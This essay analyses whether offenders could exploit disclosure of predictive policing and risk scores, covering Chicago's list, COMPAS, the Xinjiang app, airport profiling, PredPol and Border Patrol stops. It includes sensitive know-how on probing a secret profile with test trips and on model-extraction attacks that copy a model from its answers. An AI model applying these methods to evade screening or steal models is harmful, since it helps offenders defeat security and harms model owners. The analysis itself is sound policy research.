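A gang could thus roughly estimate the score of a rival it already knew well. The estimate would be least reliable for teenagers, who tended to have the highest scores, because the adult records that Lewin mentioned did not include their arrests.

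The gang would probably gain little from the score. It combined the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting someone, and it didn't show where a person was or whether he was armed. Much of the risk came from conflicts that his rivals knew about because they were involved in them. The Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* describes Shaquon Thomas, a rapper known as Young Pappy, who survived a shooting at 18 and died in another at 19, in what police called a running gang feud. His score was near the top of the list. He died in May 2015, two years before the police released the file or its inputs, so his killers probably needed neither.

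Complete police records would allow much better predictions. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on Chicago's arrest and victimisation records for almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, almost 13% were victims of a shooting within 18 months. A gang does not have those records, and a citywide ranking would mostly list people it doesn't know.

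Leaked scores with names attached were a more serious risk than a copy of the formula. The inspector general found that every sworn officer could look up scores, that nobody monitored who did, and that several outside agencies received them. One corrupt officer could have given a gang its rivals' scores. Those scores would have stayed current for a long time, because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. For the same reason, the public file, which had no names, was probably much less out of date than its 2016 cut-off suggested.

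The police later published more detail. Their web page for the successor model described a file that gave each person's risk tier, the percentage that each attribute contributed to it, and the number of times the person's co-arrestees had been involved in violence. Readers could have used those percentages to see what had driven a particular result without running a regression. The file also listed people by the permanent number that the police assign to everyone they arrest and fingerprint, so anyone who could match a number to a name could have read that person's assessment. This file came closer to the danger Lewin described than the 2017 release had.

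The inspector general's 2020 review of the program listed six areas of concern, and misuse by gangs was not one of them. This is only weak evidence that gangs did not misuse the program, because the review dealt with how the police had run it.

### The COMPAS court score

In Chicago, outsiders had the scores and most of the inputs but no formula. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, printed a formula for the violence score in its guide for practitioners, but the formula turned out to be misleading. It lowered the score by a fixed amount for each year of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked the formula against court records from Broward County, Florida, many of which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained and published.

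The researchers tried to isolate the effect of age rather than run a regression on all the available columns, which would have been unreliable because the records lacked many of the defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. According to the guide, a person's current age and age at first arrest could lower the score, and everything else could only raise it. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors. If the guide was right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

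Each extra year of age lowered the general reoffending score by about 0.056 points up to the age of 33, 0.032 points between 33 and 50, and 0.021 points after that. The estimate is based on 100 people and assumes that some of them had the lowest-risk answers to questions the researchers could not see.

Northpointe replied that the equation was a "clearly informal" description and that the guide was not a technical document. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) rejected the claim of informality, writing "It is an equation!", and took the reply as a sign that they had been right about the bend.

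The researchers had much less success with the rest of the formula. They lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. Criminal history, which they expected to matter a great deal, explained little of what remained after they subtracted the effect of age. Northpointe then pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relationship became somewhat clearer.

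Tan and colleagues also struggled to copy COMPAS. Every type of model they tried was typically off by about 2 points on the 10-point scale, and adding 3,000 more people to the training data made almost no difference. Their test for missing inputs, which had found little wrong with the Chicago file, indicated that the COMPAS data lacked important ones.

Wrong assumptions about a secret formula can also distort public debate. ProPublica reported that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. Its regression assumed that scores changed with age in a straight line. Race and age were correlated in the data, so a mistake about age could show up as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. They acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could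 verify this reconstruction of the formula.

An approximate copy of the formula is of limited use to someone with a wrong score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole because of a COMPAS score based on an incorrect input. He later found the error but could not prove that it had changed his score, because he did not have the formula. A copy that is often off by 2 points out of 10 would not have proved it either.

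### The Xinjiang police app

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to collect data on the population and flag people for investigation. Some of those flagged end up in political education camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people. People with good reason to learn how the system worked had often done nothing illegal. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, describes the mobile app that connects officers to the platform.

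The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, but they used the app's source code to recreate many of the screens that officers see. A person who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

This method needs no scores or statistics, because the app on an officer's phone has to contain the forms and instructions the officer uses. The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Officers could report people for avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours. The system also sent officers to investigate people who used more electricity than "normal" or who used a phone registered to someone else. The code on the phone could reveal these categories, but not necessarily how the central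 servers combined them to flag people.

The Chicago police had argued for secrecy, saying criminals would exploit disclosure. In Xinjiang, most of the flagged behaviour was lawful, and Human Rights Watch found that much of it had no clear connection to terrorism. Someone who learned the rules and changed their habits would have been protecting themselves from arbitrary detention. The findings also helped explain why officials kept asking Muslim families whether they owned exercise equipment and how they talked to relatives abroad.

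Even so, knowing the rules would have protected people only partly. The app told officers to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number or had foreign links, and those people could do little about either. Human Rights Watch examined a version from November 2017, so the authorities had about 18 months to change the rules before outsiders could read them.

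## Can someone learn the system by testing it or watching the police?

Someone without the data file, source code or a leaked formula can still watch how a system treats people. In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that terrorists could defeat a secret airport profile this way without learning what was in it. Most police systems are harder to test because they rarely produce a clear result. Outsiders have also used dashcams and phones to measure patrols, and journalists once found millions of real forecasts on an open server.

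### Testing an airport profile

The Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), in use at US airports from 1999, compared each passenger's ticket history with a secret profile and calculated a threat score. On each flight it flagged the passengers with the highest scores, between 3% and 8% of the total, for closer inspection. It also flagged a few people at random. The government kept the details secret, arguing that criminals could otherwise defeat the system easily.

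Keeping the profile secret did not hide its results, because passengers knew when a guard unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line. The profile presumably stayed the same for long periods, so if it had not flagged someone on several flights, it probably would not flag them on the next. A terrorist group could send unarmed members on ordinary trips, note whom the system flagged, and choose someone it had missed for the attack. Random searches give no such information, because a passenger who has passed ten times without a search is as likely as anyone else to be searched on the eleventh trip.

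Suppose a group has ten members, and the profile flags each one independently with a probability of 30%. The chance that it flags all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so the chance that it misses at least one exceeds 99.999%. Even if the probability of flagging each member were 90%, the profile would miss someone about 65% of the time.

Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports that could each inspect 8% of passengers closely. One chose them all at random. The other chose 2% at random and used the profile to pick the remaining 6%. The model assumed that a close inspection leads to the arrest of an armed terrorist 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time, figures that the paper calls arbitrary. If c is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, then at the second airport:

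chance of an arrest = 0.75 × (0.02 + c) + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 0.26 + 0.5 × c

At the random airport, the chance of an arrest is 29%. The profile does better than random selection whenever c, the share of attackers it flags, is above 6%. If it flags half of all attackers, the chance of an arrest is 51%. But test flights push c towards zero, which lowers the chance to 26%. The paper describes this as four points worse than random selection, although its figures give three. The more serious loss is the 25 points that the profile seemed to add before anyone tested it.

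To find out how many test flights this would take, the students simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting. In one version, terrorists had an average score of 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30. In another, with a much better profile, the averages were 70 and 20. After about four flights without a flag, an attacker was less likely to be caught than under random selection, and after six the profile was useless. The profile's accuracy made little difference because, although a better profile flags more recruits during testing, the simulated group could keep recruiting until it found someone with a low score.

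### When testing puts an attacker off

Martonosi and Barnett (2006) questioned that assumption in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*. They pointed out that real groups have a limited number of members, and that intelligence services may know of links between them, in which case the flags would not be independent. If a system had a 30% chance of flagging all ten members of the group in the example above, and otherwise flagged none, the chance of finding an unflagged member would fall from over 99.999% to 70%.

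They also argued that testing can discourage an attack. In their example, a lone terrorist will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him for close inspection, which would stop him 85% of the time. Otherwise he gets ordinary screening, which would stop him 20% of the time. If he doesn't test the system, his overall chance of success is 41%, so he attacks. If he does test it, there is a 60% chance that he learns the profile flags him and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Testing therefore lowers his overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32% (40% of 80%).

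The result depends heavily on the terrorist acting alone. If a group has two members and the profile flags each independently, the chance that at least one gets through the test is 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. Testing would then help the terrorists. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples of deterrence exist for larger groups, but only with different numbers or linked flags.

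Chakrabarti and Strauss believed that terrorists were already using their method. They cited a Newsweek report that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the flights they later attacked. The report is weak evidence that rehearsals defeated the profile. By the students' count, CAPS failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers, which suggests that it flagged the other nine. The flags did not stop the attack, partly because the closer search did not look for box cutters, as Martonosi and Barnett note.

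Both papers recommend better basic screening for everyone. In the students' model, raising the success rate of basic screening from 25% to 40% increases the overall chance of an arrest under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. Basic screening is also harder to test than the profile. A passenger can learn whether the profile flags him by taking a harmless trip, but he would have to carry a bomb to learn whether the guards would find it.

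### Copying a model from its answers

The terrorists in *Carnival Booth* need only one person whom the profile misses. Computer scientists study a more ambitious version called model extraction, in which an outsider submits chosen inputs to a model, records the answers and uses them to build a copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes attacks that copy the model's behavior from attacks that recover its exact parameters. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) gives two main motives for extraction, which are to get a working substitute for a product and to prepare a further attack, such as finding cases that the model gets wrong. Offenders would mostly have the second motive, and they could stop long before the copy was complete.

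*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated such attacks on services run by BigML and Amazon, which returned a model's prediction for any input a customer submitted. For a simple model, the attack amounts to solving equations. The invented formula for a Chicago score, 400 − 4 × age + 30 × times shot, contains three numbers, and an outsider who could request the score of any imaginary person could find them with three requests. A person aged 0 who has never been shot scores 400. Changing the age to 1 gives 396, and changing the number of shootings to 1 instead gives 430. The analysts who studied Chicago's real file had nearly 400,000 scores but could not choose whose scores they saw.

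Vaguer answers make copying slower. If the service replied only "high" or "low", an outsider could still find the age at which the answer changes by repeatedly halving the range, but this would take about seven questions per threshold for ages from 0 to 100. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states more generally that numerical scores reveal more per question than labels do, although labels can be enough if the attacker can ask many more questions.

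Explanations can reveal even more. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have altered a decision, for example that a person of 25 would have been "low risk" at 26. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used these explanations to copy models built from decision trees, which sort people by thresholds such as an age cutoff. Their algorithm submits the midpoint of all possible inputs, and the explanation reveals the nearest threshold. The algorithm splits the inputs at that threshold and repeats the process on each part until every part has only one answer. The copy then gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

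However, the number of questions can grow quickly. With five inputs and ten thresholds for each, the worst case is on the order of 100,000 questions. Their test data included the COMPAS court records, but this does not mean they copied the commercial COMPAS score, for which the public gets no such explanations. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) groups published attacks by the number of questions they used, from fewer than 10,000 to more than a million.

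Operators can also change what they reveal. Researchers recovered some parameters of commercial language models in 2024, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that exact attacks of this kind relied on features that let users see or adjust the probabilities behind a model's output, and that providers later restricted those features.

Most police systems never offered the public anything like this. A burglar could commit a crime to see whether a patrol turned up the next night, but he would risk arrest for a single answer, and the patrol might have come anyway. In Chicago, a home visit from the police suggested that a person's score was high, but the person could not then change his age or arrest record and ask again. A police officer with access to the scores could have collected many more answers, so restricting and monitoring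 logins would do more to prevent this kind of copying than keeping the general method secret.

### What a Border Patrol stop reveals

The Border Patrol's number-plate program is closer to CAPS, because a driver can experience its decisions directly. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving a truck of parcels for families in Mexico. The officer said the stop was for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone, but Tau and Burke found from police and court records that the Border Patrol had requested it. A driver could learn more from the questions than from the stop, because they were about his route, which the authorities knew from number-plate cameras. A search found no contraband. The officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo over the cash he was carrying, but prosecutors brought no charges.

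Alek Schott learned much more by suing. In 2022, after a tip from the Border Patrol, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio held him at the roadside for over an hour and searched his car. Court records show agents knew he had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a colleague there in the morning. The case suggests that a short overnight trip towards the border can be enough to attract attention. It does not show how short the trip has to be, or whether the hotel or the meeting also counted.

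Other details came from messages between agents and deputies. Schott's lawyers recovered some that a deputy had deleted from his phone, and the Associated Press obtained more than 70 pages from a Texas county through a records request. The messages show officers exchanging tips about people who had done little more than make a quick trip to the border region and back. Reporters also learned that driving on back roads or in a rental car could arouse suspicion. A smuggler could read this in the news without testing the system, but still wouldn't know how the system combines these signs.

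Agents and police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because officers use a traffic offence to hide the tip that led to the stop. Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended something similar for airports, writing that if the government insisted on keeping CAPS, passengers should not be able to tell whether it had flagged them.

An invented example shows how much concealment matters. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain route triggers a flag. Police stop one in ten flagged cars because of the flag, and they stop one in 50 cars for ordinary traffic offences, whatever the route. If the driver completes the trip without a stop, the chance that the route triggers a flag falls only to 47%. If police do stop the car, it rises to about 86%. A trip without a stop is therefore very weak evidence to a smuggler that the route is safe. Getting through without an inspection was much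 stronger evidence at an airport where guards inspected every flagged passenger.

Human judgement adds more uncertainty because the algorithm passes unusual travel patterns to agents for inspection. The same trip might lead to a stop one week and not the next. Test trips also add to the records that the agency searches, including when it looks for drivers who seem to be avoiding checkpoints.

Concealment also makes it hard for innocent drivers to find out why police stopped them. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that his reports usually referred to such tips as "subsequent to prior knowledge". Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras. After the investigation appeared, Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency to ask how it used the cameras, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate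 reader program* (2025). In the letter, he objected that police stop flagged drivers for a "pretextual reason".

### Measuring patrols with dashcams and phones

An outsider can also watch the police instead of testing the software. Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues did this in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (2023), using 24.8 million images taken by cameras in New York taxis and ride-hailing cars between March and November 2020. They trained an image-recognition model on 9,449 labelled images to spot police vehicles. When shown one image with a police vehicle and one without, the model gave the first a higher score 99% of the time. It found police vehicles in 233,596 images.

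Gramercy had the heaviest police presence, almost 20 times that of Arden Heights–Rossville, the neighbourhood with the lightest. Gramercy is home to a major police training centre, so it did not necessarily have more patrols. The method also missed unmarked cars and officers on foot. The researchers tried to include foot patrols, but the people labelling the images confused officers with construction workers and cyclists in reflective vests.

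*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) used anonymised location data from more than 50 million phones, which made it possible to follow officers outside their cars. Apps collected the data between February and November 2017. The researchers looked for phones that regularly visited police stations and moved in ways that fitted a patrol shift, and identified 9,557 likely officers in 21 large US cities. The number they found in each city had a correlation of 0.97 with the FBI's figures for the size of the force. The correlation for officers per resident was only 0.48, partly because the 0.97 is inflated by larger cities having more officers.

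A burglar could not have used either study to find out where the police were at that moment. Both used stored data, and the phone study needed up to a month of station visits and a complete shift to identify an officer. The phones typically reported their location about every ten minutes, long enough for a patrol car to cross several neighbourhoods. In the six cities with arrest data, the researchers observed an average of 27 officer-hours per neighbourhood over the ten months, or about five minutes a day.

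The dashcam images were also too sparse. The main analysis used 20.8 million images from about six weeks, spread over more than 6,000 census areas. That is at most about 80 images per area per day, though the paper gives a much lower average of 168 for the whole period. About one photo in 100 showed a police car, according to Gothamist's *NYPD does not report where it deploys police*. Even at 80 images a day, an observer would see less than one police car per area per day.

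Tracking police live is possible in principle. The dashcam model could process new images as they arrived, and someone with a live feed of phone locations could follow phones already linked to police stations. But the observer would need a company to supply the feed, and would still miss any officer who was neither near a participating camera nor carrying a phone in the sample.

Long-term observation is better at finding places that the police visit regularly. In the hypothetical division described earlier, a patrol car was in each forecast box 1.7% of the time. Suppose the figure is 0.5% on other streets. Someone who checked a street at 1,000 random moments would expect to see a patrol car about 17 times if the street was in a box and 5 times if it wasn't. With 80 checks, the expected numbers would be 1.4 and 0.4, too close to tell apart reliably. By the time the observer had enough sightings,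 many short-lived boxes would have moved. Like late crime data, observation mostly reveals lasting hot spots. The observer also couldn't tell whether officers came because of the software, a 911 call or a nearby police station.

The work also takes more time and computing power than most burglars could manage. Franchi spent six months refining the model, and the project needed terabytes of images and hundreds of hours of computing. Franchi and colleagues concluded that ordinary citizens could not realistically monitor the police this way and called on departments to publish summaries of where they deploy officers.

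### PredPol's open storage

Journalists at Gizmodo and The Markup obtained PredPol's forecasts with much less effort. A page on the Los Angeles police's public website listed the department's PredPol reporting areas, with links to PredPol cloud storage that had no password protection. The storage also held tens of thousands of documents from dozens of other departments. The journalists downloaded the files on 8 June 2020 and again on 31 January 2021, and collected the 7.8 million predictions mentioned earlier. Not all the customers were police forces. One was using the software to predict oil theft in Venezuela, and another to predict protests in Bahrain.

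The journalists kept 5.9 million predictions from 38 American police agencies for their analysis. For 17 of the agencies, the predictions run up to 30 January 2021, the day before the second download. Anyone who found the storage then could have read forecasts about a day old. That is recent enough to be useful, because nearly all the boxes in the Los Angeles trial stayed the same from one day to the next.

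Each report was a one-page map that marked the centre of every box and gave the shift in which officers should patrol it. The files showed where the grid lay and how many boxes there were, which the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had to guess. Keeping the formula secret would not have prevented this, because the forecasts themselves were exposed. The storage has since been secured, but it is unclear who else had found it.

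Even these files did not show where officers went. The Markup sent more than 100 public records requests to find out how the forecasts affected policing, but most agencies refused to provide data. Only one agency provided more than a few days of records on when its officers responded to predictions, and those records were so sparse that the journalists doubted their accuracy.

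## How much would knowing the forecast help an offender?

Someone who found the PredPol files on the open server could have avoided the predicted boxes, but this would have helped only if officers spent much more time there than on other streets. In the cities that kept records, officers usually spent little time in the boxes, and most burglaries happened elsewhere. The files would have helped most burglars very little. They would be more useful to a crew that always works in the same few hot spots, or to burglars in a city that patrols its boxes heavily.

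### A five-minute break-in

In a hypothetical city, officers make one 15-minute visit to each forecast box during a 12-hour (720-minute) shift. A burglar who needs five minutes starts at a random moment. The break-in overlaps the visit if it starts while the officers are there or in the five minutes before they arrive, a window of 20 minutes. The chance of an overlap is therefore 20/720, or about 2.8%.

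On streets outside the boxes, officers spend one minute per shift. The window there is six minutes, so the chance of an overlap is 6/720, or about 0.8%. A burglar who uses the list to move out of a box lowers the chance of an overlap by about 1.9 percentage points. The chance of arrest falls by less than that, because officers in the street may not notice a break-in at the back of a house.

Moving also has a cost. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues found about 3.5 times as much crime per square kilometre in the algorithm's boxes as in the whole division, which suggests that thieves find better targets there. Suppose our burglar expects to steal $100 less elsewhere, and half of all overlaps end in an arrest. Whether to move then depends on how much the burglar would pay to avoid being arrested:

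| Length of the visit to the box | Chance of overlap in the box | Reduction from moving | Moving pays if avoiding arrest is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.4% | 0.6 points | $36,000 |
| 15 minutes | 2.8% | 1.9 points | $10,300 |
| 30 minutes | 4.9% | 4.0 points | $5,000 |
| 60 minutes | 9.0% | 8.2 points | $2,400 |

Many people would pay more than $10,300 to stay out of prison, so a burglar who trusted these numbers might well move.

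But a burglar who chooses streets the way other offenders do would rarely be in a box anyway, because the boxes in the Southwest Division contained only 4.7% of burglaries and vehicle crimes. With 15-minute visits, this burglar's average chance of an overlap is 0.92%. Avoiding every box lowers it to 0.83%, or about one fewer overlap per 1,100 break-ins.

### How long officers stay in the boxes

In the Los Angeles field trial, officers who had the algorithm's map spent an average of 31 minutes per day in each box, or close to fifteen minutes per shift. The average stop lasted about 20 minutes, so a typical box got roughly three visits every two days, and on many shifts no officers visited.

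PredPol told officers to spend far more time in a box, "about 6 minutes per hour", as Jabri notes in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). Twelve six-minute visits in a 12-hour shift would overlap a five-minute break-in 18% of the time, so the list would be much more useful to a burglar in a city that followed this advice.

The number of visits can matter more than the total time. Fifteen one-minute passes take as long as one 15-minute visit, but they raise the chance of an overlap from 2.8% to 12.5% if the passes are more than five minutes apart. But an officer who drives through in a minute is less likely to notice a burglary. An offender can't tell from the list of boxes which kind of patrol to expect.

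By 2019, most police visits to the boxes in Los Angeles were drive-throughs. The LAPD inspector general's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* analysed vehicle-location records for that January. Police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes; 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. About a third of the boxes had three visits or fewer all month, although some of them may have been on the list for only a few days. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility, so a burglar would presumably not need the forecast to know to avoid it.

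Even the department did not know exactly how long its officers spent in the boxes, and a burglar with a perfect copy of the forecast would have known less about how the police used it. The department had two tracking systems, one of which relied on officers to report when they entered and left. For 2018, one system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and 9 in the Harbor area, while the other recorded 901 and 373. The inspector general also checked five visits that had supposedly lasted more than ten hours and found that the officers had been working elsewhere.

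### Whether the patrols reduced crime

If patrols in the boxes deter offenders, publishing the list could weaken that effect. The Los Angeles trial was meant to measure the effect over 510 test days, counting each of the three divisions separately. Each day a random draw decided whether officers got the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical apart from the locations, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds.

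Mohler and colleagues compared each division's daily burglaries and vehicle crimes with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. When officers had the algorithm's map, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction from an estimated 58.17 without the patrols. The effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

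In the paper, the 7.4% reduction is relative to no patrols in the boxes at all. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime-prevention research, rates the program "Promising" but describes the figure as a comparison with the analysts' patrols. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error the researchers report is compatible with a reduction of about 1% to 14%.

The random draw decided which map officers used but not how long they patrolled. Officers would have had less time to patrol the boxes on busy days, when there may also have been more crime. This could make the patrols look more effective than they were.

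If the estimate is right, publishing the boxes could add roughly four burglaries and vehicle crimes a week in a division, assuming every offender there had the list and the patrols stopped deterring anyone. The real increase would probably be smaller, since few offenders would look up the list and a passing patrol car would still deter some.

A later experiment in Philadelphia tested a heavier response. Researchers randomly assigned small areas of the city to get a marked police car, an unmarked car, officers who merely knew about the forecast, or ordinary policing. Property crime was 31% lower in the areas with marked cars, according to the National Academies' workshop record *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), which summarises a talk by Jerry Ratcliffe, one of the researchers. But this amounted to only three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas, and there was no difference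 in violent crime. A burglar would learn much more from a forecast that commits a marked car to an area than from one that officers merely keep in mind.

### What happened when police stopped seeing a box

Jabri studied individual boxes in an unnamed American city of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019 the police there added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime forecast, which changed the list of boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old list, but officers no longer received it. Jabri could therefore compare the boxes on the old list before the change, when officers were told to patrol them, with the boxes on that list afterwards. The comparison allowed for each location's usual crime level, its recent crimes, and whether it was also on the new list.

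Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly 30% of the average of 9.3. When Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, the reduction was 4.8 incidents, or 19%. If burglars had moved next door, the number of incidents prevented should have fallen, but it rose. The study could not rule out moves to more distant streets or show what burglars would do if they had the list.

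A 30% reduction is surprisingly large given that officers patrolled the boxes only between calls. The city did not record where its patrol cars went, so Jabri could not check how much time they spent there. Reports of gunfire in the boxes rose, which Jabri took as a sign that officers were present to hear shots or that residents were more willing to call. A second method, comparing boxes just above and just below the cutoff for the list, gave a reduction of 64%. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

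One possible explanation is that offenders react to the police they see rather than to the true odds of being caught. A burglar who notices a patrol car might go home for the night, even though the car was about to leave. If so, the overlap figures understate how much patrols deter. A burglar who read the list might also overestimate the danger in the boxes and avoid them.

The patrols also affected people other than burglars. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes, with no comparable fall for Black people. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose. Jabri concluded that the patrols reduced crime but widened racial disparities in arrests.

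Jabri also suggested that secrecy might help because the boxes change every shift, which makes them harder to avoid. Traditional hot spots stay in the same place, so offenders can learn where the police will be and go elsewhere. Jabri's earlier version of *Algorithmic Policing* (2021) gives an idea of how much the boxes changed in this city. Of the 1,924 locations that appeared on the old list at least once in about nine months, 48% appeared on fewer than six day shifts, and 83% on 30 or fewer. Publishing each day's list before the shift would remove offenders' uncertainty about where the boxes will be.

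### When police ignore the forecast

In many places, a forecast seems to have made little difference to what the police did. The Markup obtained arrest records from 11 departments that used PredPol and found that the arrest rate near forecast locations was the same on days when the software had predicted a crime there as on days when it had not.

The patrols may still have had an effect. PredPol claimed its software would reduce arrests because officers would deter crimes instead of catching people afterwards. A little deterrence could cancel out a few extra arrests. The Markup made no claim about cause. Still, someone worried about arrest would have learned little from the day's list. The neighbourhoods PredPol targeted most often did have more arrests per resident, so a map of past arrests would have been a better guide.

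When The Markup later asked the departments whether they could point to an arrest that came directly from a prediction, none could.

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, is the only place where journalists could compare a long run of PredPol predictions with both reported crimes and police visits. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Officers visited the predicted area during the predicted period in only 129 cases. The police said these visits were coincidences, because they had rarely if ever used the software to direct patrols.

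In Plainfield, the overlap calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that a five-minute break-in in a randomly chosen box would overlap a recorded police visit. The recorded visits lasted about 20 minutes, while each prediction covered a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Dispatchers logged these visits when officers radioed in, so the records probably missed some cars just passing through. Even so, a burglar who avoided 80 predictions a day would have gained almost nothing.

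The forecasts were also poor guides to crime. The Markup removed the predictions that had a police visit, in case the officers had prevented the crime, and tested the other 23,631:

- Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a reported crime of that type at the right place and time, a success rate of 0.6%.
- Of 10,141 burglary predictions, about 0.1% were correct. They anticipated 8 of the 116 reported burglaries.
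- For all the crime types that the software predicted, it anticipated 34 of 336 reported crimes, or 10%.

The journalists counted any crime inside a 600-foot square, which was generous because PredPol's boxes were slightly less than 500 feet across. But they could test only against reported crimes, and victims leave many offences unreported.

The tiny success rates make the software look worse than it was, because it issued 80 predictions a day for types of crime that happened only about once a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. The 10% figure is more informative, and it means that the forecast missed the place or time of 90% of the crimes.

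A burglar who wants to know where other thieves find good targets needs an accurate forecast. If he wants to avoid the police, even an inaccurate forecast is useful as long as officers follow it, because it shows where they will patrol.

In practice, officers tend to ignore forecasts they don't trust. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that his department got rid of the software because it hardly used it, and mentioned concerns about its accuracy. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a thesis that her officers routinely questioned PredPol's method and thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. If they were right, they would have patrolled many of the same places without the software, and a burglar who knew Elgin well could have guessed many of those places too.

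### Is the risk "remote"?

New York's police have argued that criminals could use the source code of the department's forecasting software to learn where officers will patrol and evade them. In 2017 the city council considered a bill that would have made agencies publish such code. In *Testimony on Int. 1696, Relating to the Disclosure of Source Code*, Levinson-Waldman (2017) supported the bill on behalf of the Brennan Center. She told the council that "this risk is remote", because the forecasts only identify areas where officers should spend "some fraction of each shift", not where each officer is at every moment.

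For ordinary burglary, the evidence supports her argument. The fraction was small in Los Angeles and close to zero in Plainfield, and the code alone would reveal even less than the list of boxes. But her argument depends on how the police use the forecast. If a department kept a marked car in each box for hours, publishing the list in advance would reveal much more.

A police chief could reply that the averages are misleading, because a crew planning a crime needs only one unguarded place and can choose the house and the night, while the police have to cover a whole city. Small advantages also add up for people who offend often. In the invented city with 15-minute visits, a crew that commits 50 burglaries, all in boxes, has a 76% chance of overlapping a patrol at least once. If the crew uses the list to stay out of the boxes, the chance falls to 34%.

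This is a real advantage only for a crew that would otherwise work entirely in boxes. If the crew spread its burglaries the way other offenders in the Southwest Division did, its chance without the list would be 37%, and the list would lower it by only three percentage points. Unguarded places are also easy to find without software, since nearly 99% of the division lay outside the boxes.

The reply is more convincing when the target is fixed. Thieves who want to rob a particular warehouse cannot switch to another street, but they can wait for a night when it is not in a box. In Jabri's city, where many locations appeared on the list only briefly, they might not have to wait long. They would gain about two percentage points at the patrol levels in the example. That may be worthwhile for a large theft, and it would matter more for a planned killing, where a single success does much more harm.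 They would still face alarms, guards, witnesses and any passing officer.

Live data on where officers are would help these thieves far more than any forecast. In the example, the list cannot reduce the chance of an overlap below 0.8%, the figure for a street outside the boxes. A live map of patrol cars could bring it close to zero, even inside the boxes, so the thieves would not have to give up the best targets. The map would also show cars answering calls, which no crime forecast can predict.

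Police departments already collect this kind of data. PredPol's system in Los Angeles recorded the address, time and length of each police car's visit to a box, and which unit made it. A burglar who could read these records as they came in would have known which boxes had a police car in them.

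## Do offenders learn and adapt to police patterns?

Some offenders adapt quickly when enforcement is easy to predict. In Rajasthan, India, drunk drivers seem to have switched roads when police kept their checkpoints in one place. In Chile, sellers of illegal fish learned within a month how to get past inspectors. Both groups learned by meeting the authorities in person, which burglars seldom do in the areas where software predicts crime.

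### Looking for a real case

None of the investigations described so far reports an offender who rebuilt a police forecast or used published crime data to avoid a patrol. The nearest examples are the September 11 hijackers' reported rehearsal flights and the drivers who seemed to avoid Border Patrol checkpoints, and neither required crime data. A police department fighting a records request would have good reason to mention such a case if it knew of one, so the lack of reported cases suggests that they are rare or that police don't notice them.

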